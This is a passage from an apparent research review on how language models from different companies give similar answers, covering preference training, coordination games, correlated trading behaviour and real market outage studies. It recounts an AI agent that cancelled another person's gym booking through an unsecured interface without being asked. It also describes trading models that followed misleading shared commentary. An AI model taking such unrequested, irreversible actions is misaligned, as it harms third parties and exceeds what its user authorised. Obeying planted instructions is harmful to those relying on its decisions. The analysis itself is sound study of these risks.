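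The same calculation shows how preference training could make different companies' models more or less alike, depending on whether the companies reward the same answers and how strongly training shifts the models toward them. Two models that both start at 50, 30 and 20% agree 38% of the time. If both companies use the rewards above with β at 0.1, their models agree 65% of the time. If one company's rewards run in the opposite order, with willow highest, the models agree only 21% of the time.

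The formula describes the target of training, which a real model may not reach. It also doesn't cover the final stage of OLMo 3, which uses reinforcement learning without the penalty and rewards verifiable success. When several replies earn the same reward, this objective favors none of them over the others. Karouzos and colleagues found that versions of OLMo 3 trained this way directly from the base model kept an average of 93% of the base model's variety.

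### Training on other models' replies

Developers often use one model's replies to train another. OLMo 3's fine-tuning examples, for instance, include text from Alibaba's QwQ, DeepSeek's R1 and several OpenAI models. If this practice spreads preferences, models trained on the same model's replies should resemble one another even when different companies build them.

The large loss of variety in the Think version, whose examples came from only two teachers, fits this explanation. But the Think and Instruct examples also differed in content and format, and the Instruct version started from a Think checkpoint. Karouzos and colleagues did not vary the number of teachers alone. They also measured variety within each model, so their results can't show whether students of one teacher agree more with each other than with students of another.

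### Built-in reasoning

A company can also change how uniform a model's answers are without retraining it. In the census, for example, built-in reasoning made answers more conventional in 22 of the 25 models where users could turn it off. On average, the default answers, given with reasoning on, were about 1.5 times as likely among the other models as the answers with reasoning off.

Turning reasoning off did not restore variety in OLMo 3 Think. Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section so the model would answer immediately. The distance between its final answers hardly changed on most tasks, although stories became slightly more varied. Accuracy fell by 8 to 32% on six tasks with verifiable answers.

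The results may differ because the 25 census models could be set to answer without reasoning, while OLMo 3 Think had learned to reason first. The studies also measured different things, and a model's answers can become less conventional without becoming more spread out. Applying both measures to the same models would show which explanation is right.

### Two DeepSeek releases from one base model

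DeepSeek v3-0324 (1.61 bits of surprisal) and v3.2 (3.23 bits) show how much training after the base model can matter. Parikh found that v3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, while v3.2 did so in 7. Their most frequent answers differed in 40 categories.

At a temperature of zero, the scores were 1.48 and 2.03 bits, so the gap shrank by about two thirds. Most of the difference came from how widely v3.2 spread its answers, and the rest from differences in the models' most likely answers. An earlier test on a subset of categories found the same contrast when one hosting company served both models.

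DeepSeek made v3-0324 by revising the post-training of its V3 model, partly with reasoning text from R1. It made v3.2 through continued training and a new reinforcement-learning method. Both models, or the models they were built from, were trained on model-written reasoning text, so such text doesn't always make a model conventional. The releases differ in too many ways to identify which choice mattered, but their shared pretraining did not determine how uniform they became. DeepSeek's later V4 models scored 1.81 and 1.89, much closer to v3-0324's score than to v3.2's.

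### Methods that restore variety

Raising the temperature is the simplest remedy, but its effect is limited. Liu asked Qwen3-14B 50 questions five times each and found that the share of questions whose replies all fell into one group dropped from 62% at a temperature of 0.3 to 38% at 1.5. In the tree example, a higher temperature could reverse some of the sharpening without harm, but in a long reply it also makes all the other words more random. Murthy and colleagues found that high temperatures often made answers unusable while adding little conceptual diversity.

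Murthy and colleagues also tried describing a different person in each prompt. Unrelated or scrambled text placed before the question increased diversity more than these personas did. Different contexts can therefore make copies of a model answer differently, but those differences may not correspond to differences between real people.

Another approach, which Zhang and colleagues (2025) call verbalized sampling, is to ask the model for several answers with their probabilities, then draw one at random. According to Liu, they recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity this way without retraining. The method requires longer replies and a program to make the random draw. Always taking the most probable answer would lose the added variety.

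Developers can instead change what training rewards. Liu describes DivPO, which trains on preferred replies that are both good and rare, and H-DPO, which adds a bonus for entropy. Both counteract the sharpening in the formula above, but Liu had not yet tested whether they reduce the share of questions whose replies all fall into one group. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos's gains in story diversity suggest that such training can work without an obvious loss of quality, at least for stories.

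Skipping supervised fine-tuning and preference training preserves much more variety but can make a model's output worse. The OLMo 3 versions that used only reinforcement learning answered 50 to 61% of grade-school maths problems correctly on the first attempt, while the Think version answered 93% correctly. A judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with more than 97% of the time for the Think and Instruct versions.

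Some of the variety in base models consists of mistakes and is not worth keeping. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, more than 90% of the loss in variety disappeared on one coding test, but 83% of it remained on a test of following instructions. Restoring all of a base model's variety would therefore bring back mostly errors on the coding test and mostly valid alternatives on the instruction-following test.

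Restoring variety within each model also doesn't stop the models from sharing the same most common answer. In the earlier example, if two models both go from answering oak 78% of the time back to 50%, their agreement rate falls from 0.65 to 0.38, but oak is still the most common answer from both.

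## What happens when agents are rewarded for matching or for differing

Giving similar answers is an advantage when agents are rewarded for matching and a disadvantage when they are rewarded for differing. For example, two friends who lose each other in a city want to go to the same place, while two drivers who take the same narrow road slow each other down. But a model's answers might become more or less predictable when its instructions mention such a reward, so they may not be as similar as they are without one.

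### Focal points

In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling described a game in which two players who can't communicate each choose heads or tails, and both win a prize if their choices match. The payoffs give no reason to prefer either side, so players who considered only the payoffs would match half the time. People match much more often because most choose heads. Heads is a focal point, an option people pick to match others because it stands out.

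If the players instead win by choosing different sides, choosing heads no longer helps. One player has to take heads and the other tails, and the labels don't help players in identical positions decide who takes which. The payoffs are the same as in the matching game with the labels on one player's coin swapped, so people's success at matching comes from the labels.

Ballestero and colleagues use this idea to separate two kinds of similarity. Primary monoculture is the similarity of agents' choices when they are not rewarded for matching or differing. Strategic monoculture is the change in similarity when they are. For example, when models were asked for a positive number with no incentive, 37% of the answers were 7 and 6% were 1. When matching was rewarded, 79% of the answers were 1. The models' shared tendency to answer 7 is primary monoculture, and the shift to 1 is strategic.

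### Why the agreement rate is also the score

Suppose two players make the same choice with probability A, their agreement rate, and each earns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each player's expected payoff is then A in a game that rewards matching and 1 − A in a game that rewards differing.

Suppose both players are copies of one model with the same instructions, and the model always gives the same answer to the same input. Then A = 1, so the copies always win at matching and always lose at differing. Better reasoning can't help them differ, because any argument that leads one copy to choose tails leads the other to choose it too.

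Players can avoid making the same choice by randomizing or by being different from each other. If one player chooses among the twelve months at random, with equal chances, the pair will on average succeed in 11 of 12 differing games but only 1 of 12 matching games, whatever the other player does. Differing should therefore be the easier task when there are many options. Two different models can do even better than random choice, since they never match if one always answers March and the other always answers June.

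### Three versions of the same questions

To measure both kinds of monoculture, Ballestero and colleagues asked their twelve open questions in three versions. One, described earlier, had no incentive, one rewarded matching another participant, and one rewarded differing from another participant. Each of the 301 people took part in only one version, while all 16 models answered every question in all three. In the two versions with a reward, the instructions said that another language model was answering the same question.

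| Agreement rate | No incentive | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |

People and models both matched more often when rewarded for matching and less often when rewarded for differing. The models were much better than people at matching, even when paired with a different model. They were worse than people at differing, which should be the easier task.

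A difference of a few percentage points matters when many agents act at once. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, so an agreement rate of 4% means about 198 clashing pairs, 9% about 446, and 27% about 1,337. The average agent makes the same choice as about 4, 9 or 27 others. The figure of 446 applies only if every agent runs on a different model. If the hundred agents were divided equally among three models, there would be about 740 clashing pairs.

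How much less models respond than people depends on how the response is measured. Rewarding participants for differing reduced agreement by about three quarters among people and between different models, and by about half among copies of one model. Under this reward, different models still agreed with each other more often than people did, mainly because they agreed more often to begin with.

Both versions with a reward also told the models to think thoroughly before answering, and the version without a reward did not, so some of the difference from the no-reward version could come from the extra thinking. The extra thinking can't explain the gap between 72% when models were rewarded for matching and 27% when they were rewarded for differing, because those two sets of instructions were otherwise the same.

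Individual models also varied widely around these averages. Google's Gemma 3 27B agreed with its copies 92 or 93% of the time in all three versions, so the rewards made almost no difference. DeepSeek-R1's agreement rate fell from 65% with no incentive to 11% when it was rewarded for differing, the lowest figure for any model but still well above the human one. Three models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, agreed with their copies slightly less when rewarded for matching than with no incentive. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

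### The same unusual answers

When Ballestero and colleagues rewarded differing, the models often avoided the most obvious answers but chose the same less obvious ones.

| Question | Models' most common answer with no incentive | Models' most common answer when rewarded for differing | People's most common answer when rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A letter | a (27%) | q (33%) | a (7%) |
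| A colour | blue (78%) | teal (27%) | purple (12%) |
| A month | January (23%) | September (30%) | February (17%) |
| A geometric shape | triangle (39%) | pentagon (20%) | triangle (16%) |

For letters and months, the most common answer was chosen more often than with no incentive. People did well without avoiding obvious answers. Their most common letter was still "a", but they spread their other answers so widely that this hardly mattered.

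Ballestero and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash classify the strategy in each text of the models' written reasoning. With no incentive, most texts either mentioned no strategy or favoured an answer that came to mind easily. Most discussed which answer would stand out to the other player when matching was rewarded, and choosing something obscure when differing was rewarded. The share of texts with a suitable strategy rose by 68 percentage points in both cases, but agreement rates changed by only 14 points for matching and 31 for differing.

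The models thus often described a sensible strategy without carrying it out effectively. Choosing an obscure answer works against a player who picks obvious ones but fails if a copy of the same model picks the same obscure answer. Randomizing over many answers avoids this. The reasoning texts are imperfect evidence of how the models reached their answers, and some models gave only a summary of their reasoning or almost none.

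Matching can also depend on circumstances that models don't share. When rewarded for matching, 36% of people named November, compared with 11% of people with no incentive. The experiment ran on 24 November, so the people trying to match were probably using the date. The models most often named January.

### Reasoning, temperature and random lists

Models that reason before answering did better at differing than models that don't, and about equally well at matching. Averaging the paper's figures for individual models gives an agreement rate of 72% for both groups when matching was rewarded. When differing was rewarded, the agreement rate was 24% for the reasoning models and 34% for the others. The paper counts Gemma 3 as a reasoning model, although it wrote almost no reasoning. Excluding it lowers the 24% to 17%. The two groups contain different models, so reasoning itself may not be the cause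 of the difference.

Ballestero and colleagues tested ten models at the lowest and highest temperatures each model allowed. The lowest temperature raised agreement in all three versions, which helped with matching and hurt with differing. The highest lowered agreement, but not by enough to rule out chance. At both temperatures, models were still better than people at matching and worse at differing.

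Models agreed less often when Ballestero and colleagues asked each one to list 100 valid answers, or all of them for letters and months, and then pick one at random. Copies of the same model agreed 12% of the time, and different models agreed 4% of the time, which is about the human rate when differing was rewarded. The models therefore had plenty of other answers available, but they still did not choose evenly, since perfectly random choice from full lists would give an average agreement rate of about 2%.

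Telling a model that the other player was an identical copy had little effect on average, but models that don't reason first became noticeably better at differing, and randomizing came up more often in the reasoning texts. Telling the models that they were playing another person also changed little.

Ballestero and colleagues also had 14 of the models play on behalf of 50 people described by age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education. Copies of the same model then behaved more like people, although they still clashed more often than people did. Pairs drawn from all the models became worse at matching and no better at differing.

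### When matching depends on culture

The models' advantage at matching shrinks when the focal point depends on local knowledge. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) reused 28 multiple-choice questions that economists had given to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Participants either picked an option, guessed what someone else would pick, or tried to match a partner. The study covered more than 20 models, mostly open-weight, and shuffled the options.

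Each score below is the agreement rate multiplied by the number of options. Random choice gives a score of 1, and full agreement on a question with five options gives 5. Each model column pools several models from one company.

| | People | Llama models (Meta) | Qwen models (Alibaba) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, picking | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, matching | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, picking | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
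| Nottingham, matching | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People chose nearly at random when they had no reason to match, and agreed much more when they had one. The models agreed more from the start but improved less. In their main analysis, which also included OpenAI's gpt-oss models, Aharon and colleagues found that people were clearly better than models at matching in Nottingham. The table shows a smaller gap or none, perhaps because models from one company match each other more easily than models from different companies do.

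The options in one Nottingham question were Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. People who wanted to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split mainly between two answers. When the instructions placed both players in Nottingham and asked for an answer that suited people there, the models chose Saturday night almost every time. These instructions also changed the partner from a language model to a person, so the local context may not explain all of the improvement. However, the partner's identity made little difference in the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues.

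Another question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Most people who wanted to match chose Florida. The models tended to choose the first option in the list, which doesn't help players match when they see the options in different orders. Mentioning culture didn't help here, but asking for the option most different from the others did. The models then almost always chose Ontario, the only option outside the United States. This would let them match one another, but not a person who chose Florida.

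When Aharon and colleagues had the two gpt-oss models reason for longer, their matching scores stayed the same or sometimes fell. The larger model often wrote an elaborate argument that ended with choosing the first option in a shuffled list. The questions rewarded only matching, so these results don't contradict the finding that reasoning models were better at differing.

### Copies that can tell each other apart

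Newer evidence suggests that some current models can differ very reliably when rewarded for it. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, told 13 models that they were playing copies of themselves. Each copy saw a table of payoffs and chose once, without communicating. Scores run from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best. A score of 0 corresponds to an equilibrium in which both players follow the same strategy, which in a simple game that rewards differing means choosing evenly at random.

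Several small open models from Google's Gemma family did well at matching but scored below −0.5 in the differing game. Copies of the same model chose the same action far more often than random players would. GPT-5.6 Luna, by contrast, scored at least 0.86, and Gemini 3.5 Flash also beat the equilibrium in nearly all the games.

Copies with identical instructions could not have achieved such a score. If each of two copies chooses option A with probability p and option B otherwise, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. To do better, the copies need information that distinguishes them. That information was probably the player number, because Sinishaw and colleagues queried the copies as Player 1 and Player 2. A model could then follow a convention such as Player 1 taking the first option and Player 2 the second. However, the paper's discussion describes the copies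 as having no player number to break the tie.

If the player number explains the result, newer models can use a tie-breaker when they have one. A company could easily number the agents in its own system, but agents that different companies deploy for different customers usually have no common numbering, so they would have to randomize.

Larger groups were also harder for the models. In a congestion game between two teams of two or three agents, eight of the eleven open models scored below the equilibrium when there were two possible actions. With three actions, even the two best of these models scored slightly below it. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two leading models out of this game because of the cost, so it is unknown whether those models can differ as reliably in a group.

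### The crowded bar

The best-known game about avoiding a crowd is the El Farol bar problem, named after a bar in Santa Fe. The bar is enjoyable only if less than a certain share of the population comes, for instance 60%. Everyone decides independently, using only past attendance. If everyone predicts a quiet night, everyone goes and the prediction is wrong. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) describes the original version, by the economist Brian Arthur, in which simulated players use several simple rules to predict attendance. Attendance in that version stays near the threshold on average but fluctuates considerably.

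In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had groups of three or four language models choose whether to go to a bar or stay home, over 30 to 100 rounds. A model earned a point for going when the bar wasn't too full or for staying home when it was, and lost a point otherwise. In groups of four with room for two, smaller models overfilled the bar in 53.8% of rounds and larger ones in 72.5%. If each model had flipped a coin, this would have happened in 31.25% of rounds.

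The coin-flip comparison makes the models look worse than it should, because the instructions told them to maximize their own points and flipping a coin doesn't do that. Going earns points if at most one of the other three players goes, while staying home earns points only if all three go. If the players choose independently, the two choices are equally good when each player goes about 65% of the time. The bar is then too full in 57% of rounds. The smaller models therefore did about as well as self-interested players would, and only the larger models did worse.

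The figure for the larger models is also uncertain. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that their runs differed in personality instructions and randomization method as well as model size. They also classified 19 of the 20 agents in the four-player runs with large models into a group that joined an overcrowded bar in 21% of rounds on average. The bar is overcrowded when at least three of the four players go, so if that happened in 72.5% of rounds, the average player must have joined an overcrowded bar in at least 54% of rounds. The 21% and 72.5% figures are hard to reconcile if both describe the same runs.

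Personality instructions had a very large effect in groups of three when the bar had room for one. The bar was too full in 25% of rounds when all players were told to be cautious and in 89% when all were told to be optimistic. Telling every player to do the opposite of most people still overcrowded the bar in 70% of rounds. Players given this instruction still act alike if they all follow it in the same way.

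A shared tendency to go was enough to cause overcrowding, even though the optimistic players' choices were nearly uncorrelated from round to round. If three players each decide independently and go 79% of the time, a bar with room for one is too full in about 89% of rounds.

Crowding can get worse when agents see what others did. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, ran a version with ten copies of a Qwen 2.5 model. All of them saw a summary of the previous round, and some could also see particular players' past choices. The group tended to do worse as more of these choices became visible, probably because players who react alike to a crowded night all stay home on the next one. The experiment used one small, older model, so the effect may not hold for others.

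Copies can also come to behave differently through experience. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed 20 copies of GPT-4o on a grid with a bar in the middle. The copies could talk to their neighbours and kept separate memories. The instructions gave them no goal, but told those inside whether the bar was comfortable or too crowded. In all ten runs, attendance settled slightly above the crowding threshold of 12. When the bar became crowded, the share of moves in which a copy inside stayed put fell from 76.5% to 42.4%. Some copies never went in. A description of the crowding was enough to produce a partial response without a stated reward.

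### When nobody mentions the reward

In all these experiments on differing and crowding, the instructions either stated the reward or described the crowd. A deployed assistant often gets neither. Someone who asks for a restaurant near the station doesn't mention that a thousand other assistants are answering the same question. For the assistants to spread out, each would first have to recognize that others face the same choice and that differing from them would help.

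If the agents' instructions don't mention a reward for differing, the figures without an incentive are the better guide. At those rates, a hundred agents would have about 2,871 clashing pairs if they were copies of one model, 1,832 if they were different models and 693 if they were people. Stating the reward reduces these numbers to about 1,337, 446 and 198. Different models that know about the reward clash less than people who don't, but copies of one model that know about it still clash almost twice as often as those people.

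## How similar decisions add up across many agents

Counting clashing pairs works when each agent picks one option from a list. In many systems, however, agents take actions that add up, such as trading shares, ordering inventory or drawing power. The relevant measure is then how far the average or total action is from what the situation requires.

Suppose a share trades at $100 but is worth $120, and the correct response to the $20 gap is to buy 20 shares. An agent that buys 26 has a residual of +6, and one that buys 15 has a residual of −5. Their average residual is +0.5 because the two errors nearly cancel. If both agents buy 26, the average is +6. The residual correlation measures how closely agents' residuals rise and fall together across situations.

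### Why adding agents doesn't always help

Suppose there are N agents, each agent's residual has variance σ², and any two residuals have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum contains σ² once for each agent and ρσ² once for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of different agents. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

As N grows, (1 − ρ)σ²/N shrinks toward zero, but ρσ² stays the same. The table shows the variance of the average when σ² is 1.

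| Number of agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.109 | 0.505 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1009 | 0.5005 |

Even a weak correlation matters in a large population. With ρ at 0.1, the average of a thousand agents varies about as much as the average of ten independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, the average varies at least as much as that of two independent agents, however many agents there are.

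The same formula applies to yes-or-no actions. Suppose each of a thousand agents sells a share on 5% of days for reasons unrelated to its value. If they decide independently, about 50 sell on a given day, with a standard deviation of 7. If ρ is 0.5, the average is still 50, but the standard deviation is 154. On most days few agents sell, and on some days hundreds do. Testing one agent would show the same 5% in both cases.

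Correlation does not, however, detect a fixed habit that all the agents share, such as the models' preference for "oak". If every agent always buys six shares too many, the residuals never vary, so they add nothing to the variance even though the agents all make the same mistake. A researcher therefore also needs to check the average residual.

### Trading decisions by seven models

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) estimated the residual correlation between language models acting as traders. They gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied the gap between price and value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged five answers per model and scenario, then removed the part of each model's trades predicted by the gap between price and value.

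The remaining parts were more strongly correlated between more capable models. Two factors, a pair's average capability and whether both models came from the same company, together explained 47.5% of the variation in correlation when Ross and colleagues measured capability by user votes in Chatbot Arena. They explained 58.0% when the researchers used MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Sharing a company had no statistically significant effect in either analysis.

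The variance of a single model's residual was 0.021. Ross and colleagues calculated that averaging over any number of similar models could not reduce this variance below 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48 between the models' residuals.

The link with capability is less certain than one would expect from its small p-values (0.001 or less), because the 21 pairs of models overlap, as in Wenger and Kenett's creativity tests. One unusual model affects six pairs. The paper's appendix lists eight models, including Llama 3.2 3B, a small model with by far the lowest Chatbot Arena score. If it was among the seven and traded erratically, its six pairs could account for much of the trend. A fairer test would shuffle the capability scores among the seven models many times and count how often a trend this strong appears by chance.

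Random variation in answers can also make models with similar tendencies look less alike. If noise makes up half the variance in one model's averaged answers, a true correlation of 0.6 with a noise-free model would appear as 0.42. More capable models could therefore seem more alike because they answer more consistently. That consistency still matters in a real market, but it would not mean their preferences had converged.

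Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the correlated residuals can reflect well-reasoned behaviour rather than errors. They removed only the effect of the gap between price and value, so two models that both gave sensible weight to an analyst's view would still have correlated residuals.

### Whether mixing models helps

Ross and colleagues argue that using models from more companies would not address the main cause of the correlation, but the evidence for this is thin. The eight listed models come from four companies, two from each. If the seven models came from that list, only three of the 21 pairs shared a company, which is too few to rule out a sizeable company effect.

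More importantly, those three pairs contain different models, such as Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet, rather than copies of one model, so they can't show what happens when everyone switches from one model to several. Copies would share most of the 0.021 variance, so replacing them with a wide mixture of models would remove up to about half of it.

The paper's own theory also predicts a benefit. It divides the residual into a part that everyone shares, a part that only agents from one model family share, and a part unique to each agent. Suppose these have variances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. In a very large population, the average then has the following variance:

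- 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 with one model family,
- 0.2 + 0.3/4 = 0.275 with four equally common families,
- close to 0.2 with a very large number of families.

Mixing models makes agents' behavior less similar, but some similarity remains because of what all the agents share. In the simulated markets described below, Ross and colleagues attribute this remaining similarity mainly to the agents' identical starting portfolios. Agents that start with the same cash run out of it at similar times, whichever model they use. Giving them different starting portfolios would reduce this similarity without changing the models.

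### Simulated markets and misleading commentary

Ross and colleagues then placed models in a simulated market for one asset, which ran for 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, rose to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 after two thirds. The other participants were noise traders, who bought and sold at random. After each round, the price rose if traders had bought more than they sold and fell if they had sold more.

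Replacing noise traders with language models brought the price closer to the true value, and the improvement grew with the models' share of the market. The models all received a roughly accurate estimate of that value, so they agreed, and their agreement corrected the price faster.

The result reversed when every agent read the same misleading commentary. Each round included eight comments saying that the displayed value was 25 to 30% too high and that agents should trade on a lower figure. As models replaced noise traders, the average gap between price and value grew to five to seven times what it was with noise traders alone. With neutral commentary, the models still improved pricing.

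| Market made up entirely of one model | Average pricing error with accurate information | Orders in the right direction with misleading commentary |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash or Flash-Lite | 1.33 | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.69 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.10 | 42% |

With neutral commentary, every order was in the right direction. Sonnet, the most capable of the three models by the paper's measures, did worst in both columns, but three models are too few to establish a pattern. With accurate information, the models' results seem to differ because they traded different amounts in response to the same gap, and Sonnet traded the most cautiously.

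The commentary experiment is weak evidence that the models share a disposition, because it can't separate the effect of similar models from the effect of the shared comments, which told them what to do. If the displayed value is $120 and every trader assumes that it is 25% too high, they will all aim for $96. Simple programs that followed the instruction would push the price just as far off, even if different people had written them independently. The experiment does show that the models often accept a false instruction, which is a danger when many agents read the same news feed.

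Each market also contained only one model family, so the experiment can't show whether a mixture would have been less affected by the commentary. Testing this would require single-family and mixed markets, each run both with the same commentary for every agent and with different commentary for each. The comments should also leave the decision to the agent. If prices went wrong mainly in the single-family markets, even when the comments differed, similarity between the models would be the more likely cause.

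Ross and colleagues varied the models' share of the market but left the effect of population size to later work. So the claim that adding agents can't remove the floor rests on the formula and on averages of up to eight models, which followed the formula closely.

### When prices or crowds react

In a market, similar actions change the conditions every agent faces next. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, model investors whose AI systems receive correlated signals. In their model, correlation alone makes prices more volatile, but it amplifies losses only when there is also feedback, in which predictions move prices and the new prices affect the asset's value or the data used to retrain the systems.

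If each price movement leads to another r times as large, an initial movement of size 1 grows to a total of 1 + r + r² + …, or 1/(1 − r). Meng and Chen estimate r at 0.15 to 0.35, so an initial loss would grow by 18 to 54%. In their model, r increases with the share of investors who use AI, the correlation of their signals and the strength of the feedback.

These percentages are speculative and less useful than the distinction between correlation and feedback. Meng and Chen estimated the share of investors who use AI partly from how similar investment managers' holdings became between 2013 and 2024, but holdings can converge for other reasons, such as the popularity of the same large companies. The paper is also inconsistent about market depth, the market's ability to absorb trades without large price changes. It describes depth as falling when more investors use AI, but in its equations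 each trade moves the price less as AI use rises, which means greater depth.

Feedback can also make choices more varied. When everyone chooses the same restaurant, it fills up and some people go elsewhere. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulates a freight market in which prices, capacities and ratings respond to the choices of language-model agents. The agents' choices were extremely concentrated on the first day, but whether this lasted depended on the market's rules, not the mix of models. Feedback takes time to work, so it offers less protection against harm caused by the first wave of identical actions.

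### Evidence from real markets

Ross and colleagues cite the Flash Crash of 2010, long before trading programs used language models, when algorithms with similar rules briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value. For language models, some of the best evidence comes from service outages, which let researchers compare markets when a popular model is available and when it is not.

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) studied 21 ChatGPT outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024. For each of 2,340 stocks, it compared trading during an outage with trading at the same time of day on the previous five trading days.

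| | ChatGPT available | During outages |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in returns explained by one market-wide movement | 17.0% | 11.4% |
| Variation in returns explained by one industry-wide movement | 20.8% | 14.1% |

Trading volume among retail investors, who trade for themselves, fell by 5.6% during outages, and trading became slightly cheaper. Volatility fell by 9% overall, with a larger fall in the market-wide part (27.5%) than in the part specific to individual firms (12.1%). Correlated trading would produce this pattern, since movements specific to one stock tend to cancel out across a market and shared movements don't.

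Prices could also move together because ChatGPT helps people react to the same accurate news. To check this, the study examined whether price changes lasted. When ChatGPT was available, heavy retail selling predicted price movements that reversed within three to five days, which suggests overreaction. The study found no such reversal for buying, so its evidence of overreaction applies only to selling.

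The balance between retail buying and selling was steadier when ChatGPT was available, which doesn't fit the explanation well. Although He interprets the steadier balance as a sign of similar decisions, the variance formula predicts that traders who move together should make the balance swing more. ChatGPT could have kept the balance steady by always pushing investors in the same direction, but the average size of the imbalance did not detectably change.

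The study also had no data on what individual investors asked ChatGPT or how they then traded, as its author acknowledges, so its evidence that a widely used assistant makes people's trades more alike is suggestive. Because the study concerns people who take advice from one product, it can't show whether agents running on different companies' models would trade alike.

Researchers can observe the behavior of AI systems more directly in cryptocurrency markets, because public blockchains record every trade. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) combined a registry of AI outages with about five million trades by automated bots on the Ethereum blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of addresses that released new trading programs fell to 67% of its usual level. Bots already in operation kept trading as before.

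These bots apparently don't consult a language model before each trade. Ethereum processes a new batch of transactions every twelve seconds, and Wu argues that successful bots must react within milliseconds, while a call to a model takes several seconds. So similar models can't synchronize these trades as they are made. Models could still make the bots more alike by helping to write their code, but the study did not measure how similar the programs were.

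*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 language-model agents that traded crypto with real money for 21 days, all running on the same Qwen3 model. If the residual correlation between their actions were only 0.1, their average action would vary as much as that of about ten independent traders. Users wrote their own strategies and chose their own settings, which should have lowered the correlation. Comparing agents with similar instructions to agents with different ones would show by how much.

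Direct evidence about large groups of agents is scarce. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, concludes that the field "currently lacks studies of multi-agent market impact at scale".

### Why a shared algorithm may do less harm than feared

Similar decisions may not always be harmful. Hedden and Raghavan examine the common objections to a single shared algorithm, mainly in hiring, and find most of them weak. The best-known objection is that one algorithm could shut the same people out everywhere. They point out that the number of jobs stays the same, and show that using different algorithms can also leave a good candidate jobless. If every firm ranks someone second and each has a different favourite, nobody hires that person.

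A shared algorithm also isn't necessarily more likely to exclude a whole social group. If every algorithm ranks some group at the bottom, using only one guarantees that a group will be excluded, while using several may give some of its members a chance. If no algorithm does this, a shared algorithm can't exclude a whole group, but the combined choices of several algorithms can. Neither assumption is obviously more realistic.

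Uniform decisions can make discrimination easier to find and correct, because an auditor can trace the outcomes to one ranking. They also help when people in the same circumstances should be treated the same, when agents need to match each other's choices, or when everyone has accurate information about a mistake that needs correcting. In the simulated markets with accurate information, for example, variety among the agents would have helped little.

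A stronger objection is that variety pools more information. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a single algorithm could average the scores of many. In their hiring simulations, this combined algorithm chose slightly better candidates than separate algorithms, and both beat a single ordinary algorithm. However, the simulations assumed that the scores' errors were independent. Each score had an error variance of 0.25, so averaging ten scores with independent errors reduces the variance to 0.025. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the variance would fall only to about 0.14.

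Correlated errors therefore weaken the case for using several algorithms, whether separately or in combination. Hedden and Raghavan note that human recruiters also make correlated errors, such as overrating attractive candidates, so algorithms should be compared with realistic human decisions and not with perfectly independent ones. They add that competition should limit the damage, because a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks. In the models they cite, letting firms choose freely between shared and independent rankings loses at most half the total benefit of the best possible arrangement, and usually much less.

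Hedden and Raghavan consider lack of exploration perhaps the most compelling objection. Suppose a good new restaurant has an unlucky first week. If every assistant sees the same poor ratings and always recommends the place with the best record, nobody goes back and the ratings never improve. Hedden and Raghavan simulated a thousand such choices between two options. When everyone shared all the results, the group failed to identify the better option more often than when separate groups learned only from their own experience. The problem in this simulation came from sharing information, so companies could create it even with different models by connecting them to one ratings database.

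These arguments apply only partly to agents that act at the same time. Hedden and Raghavan's argument about exclusion depends on a fixed number of jobs that all get filled, and they acknowledge that hiring could become congested if many firms pursued the same candidates. In a market, by contrast, there may be too few buyers if every agent tries to sell at once, and a ranking that served each user well on an ordinary day would not prevent the price from falling.

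## Whether models from different companies act alike in unfamiliar situations

The agents in the simulated markets had one defined task, trading a single asset, but deployed agents also meet situations that nobody planned for. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) recounts a case from August 2026 in which a man asked his AI agent whether it could move him up the waitlist for a gym class, and the agent cancelled another member's reservation through an unsecured interface. He had not asked for the cancellation, and the agent could not undo it. One agent doing this inconveniences one person, but if agents from many companies all did it when such a fault appeared, the booking system would become useless.

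### The argument for synchronized behavior

Synchronized behavior means that many separately deployed systems take the same action at about the same time without agreeing to do so. The argument that AI agents are prone to it has five premises:

1. Models from different companies have similar defaults, meaning what they do when their instructions don't settle the matter.
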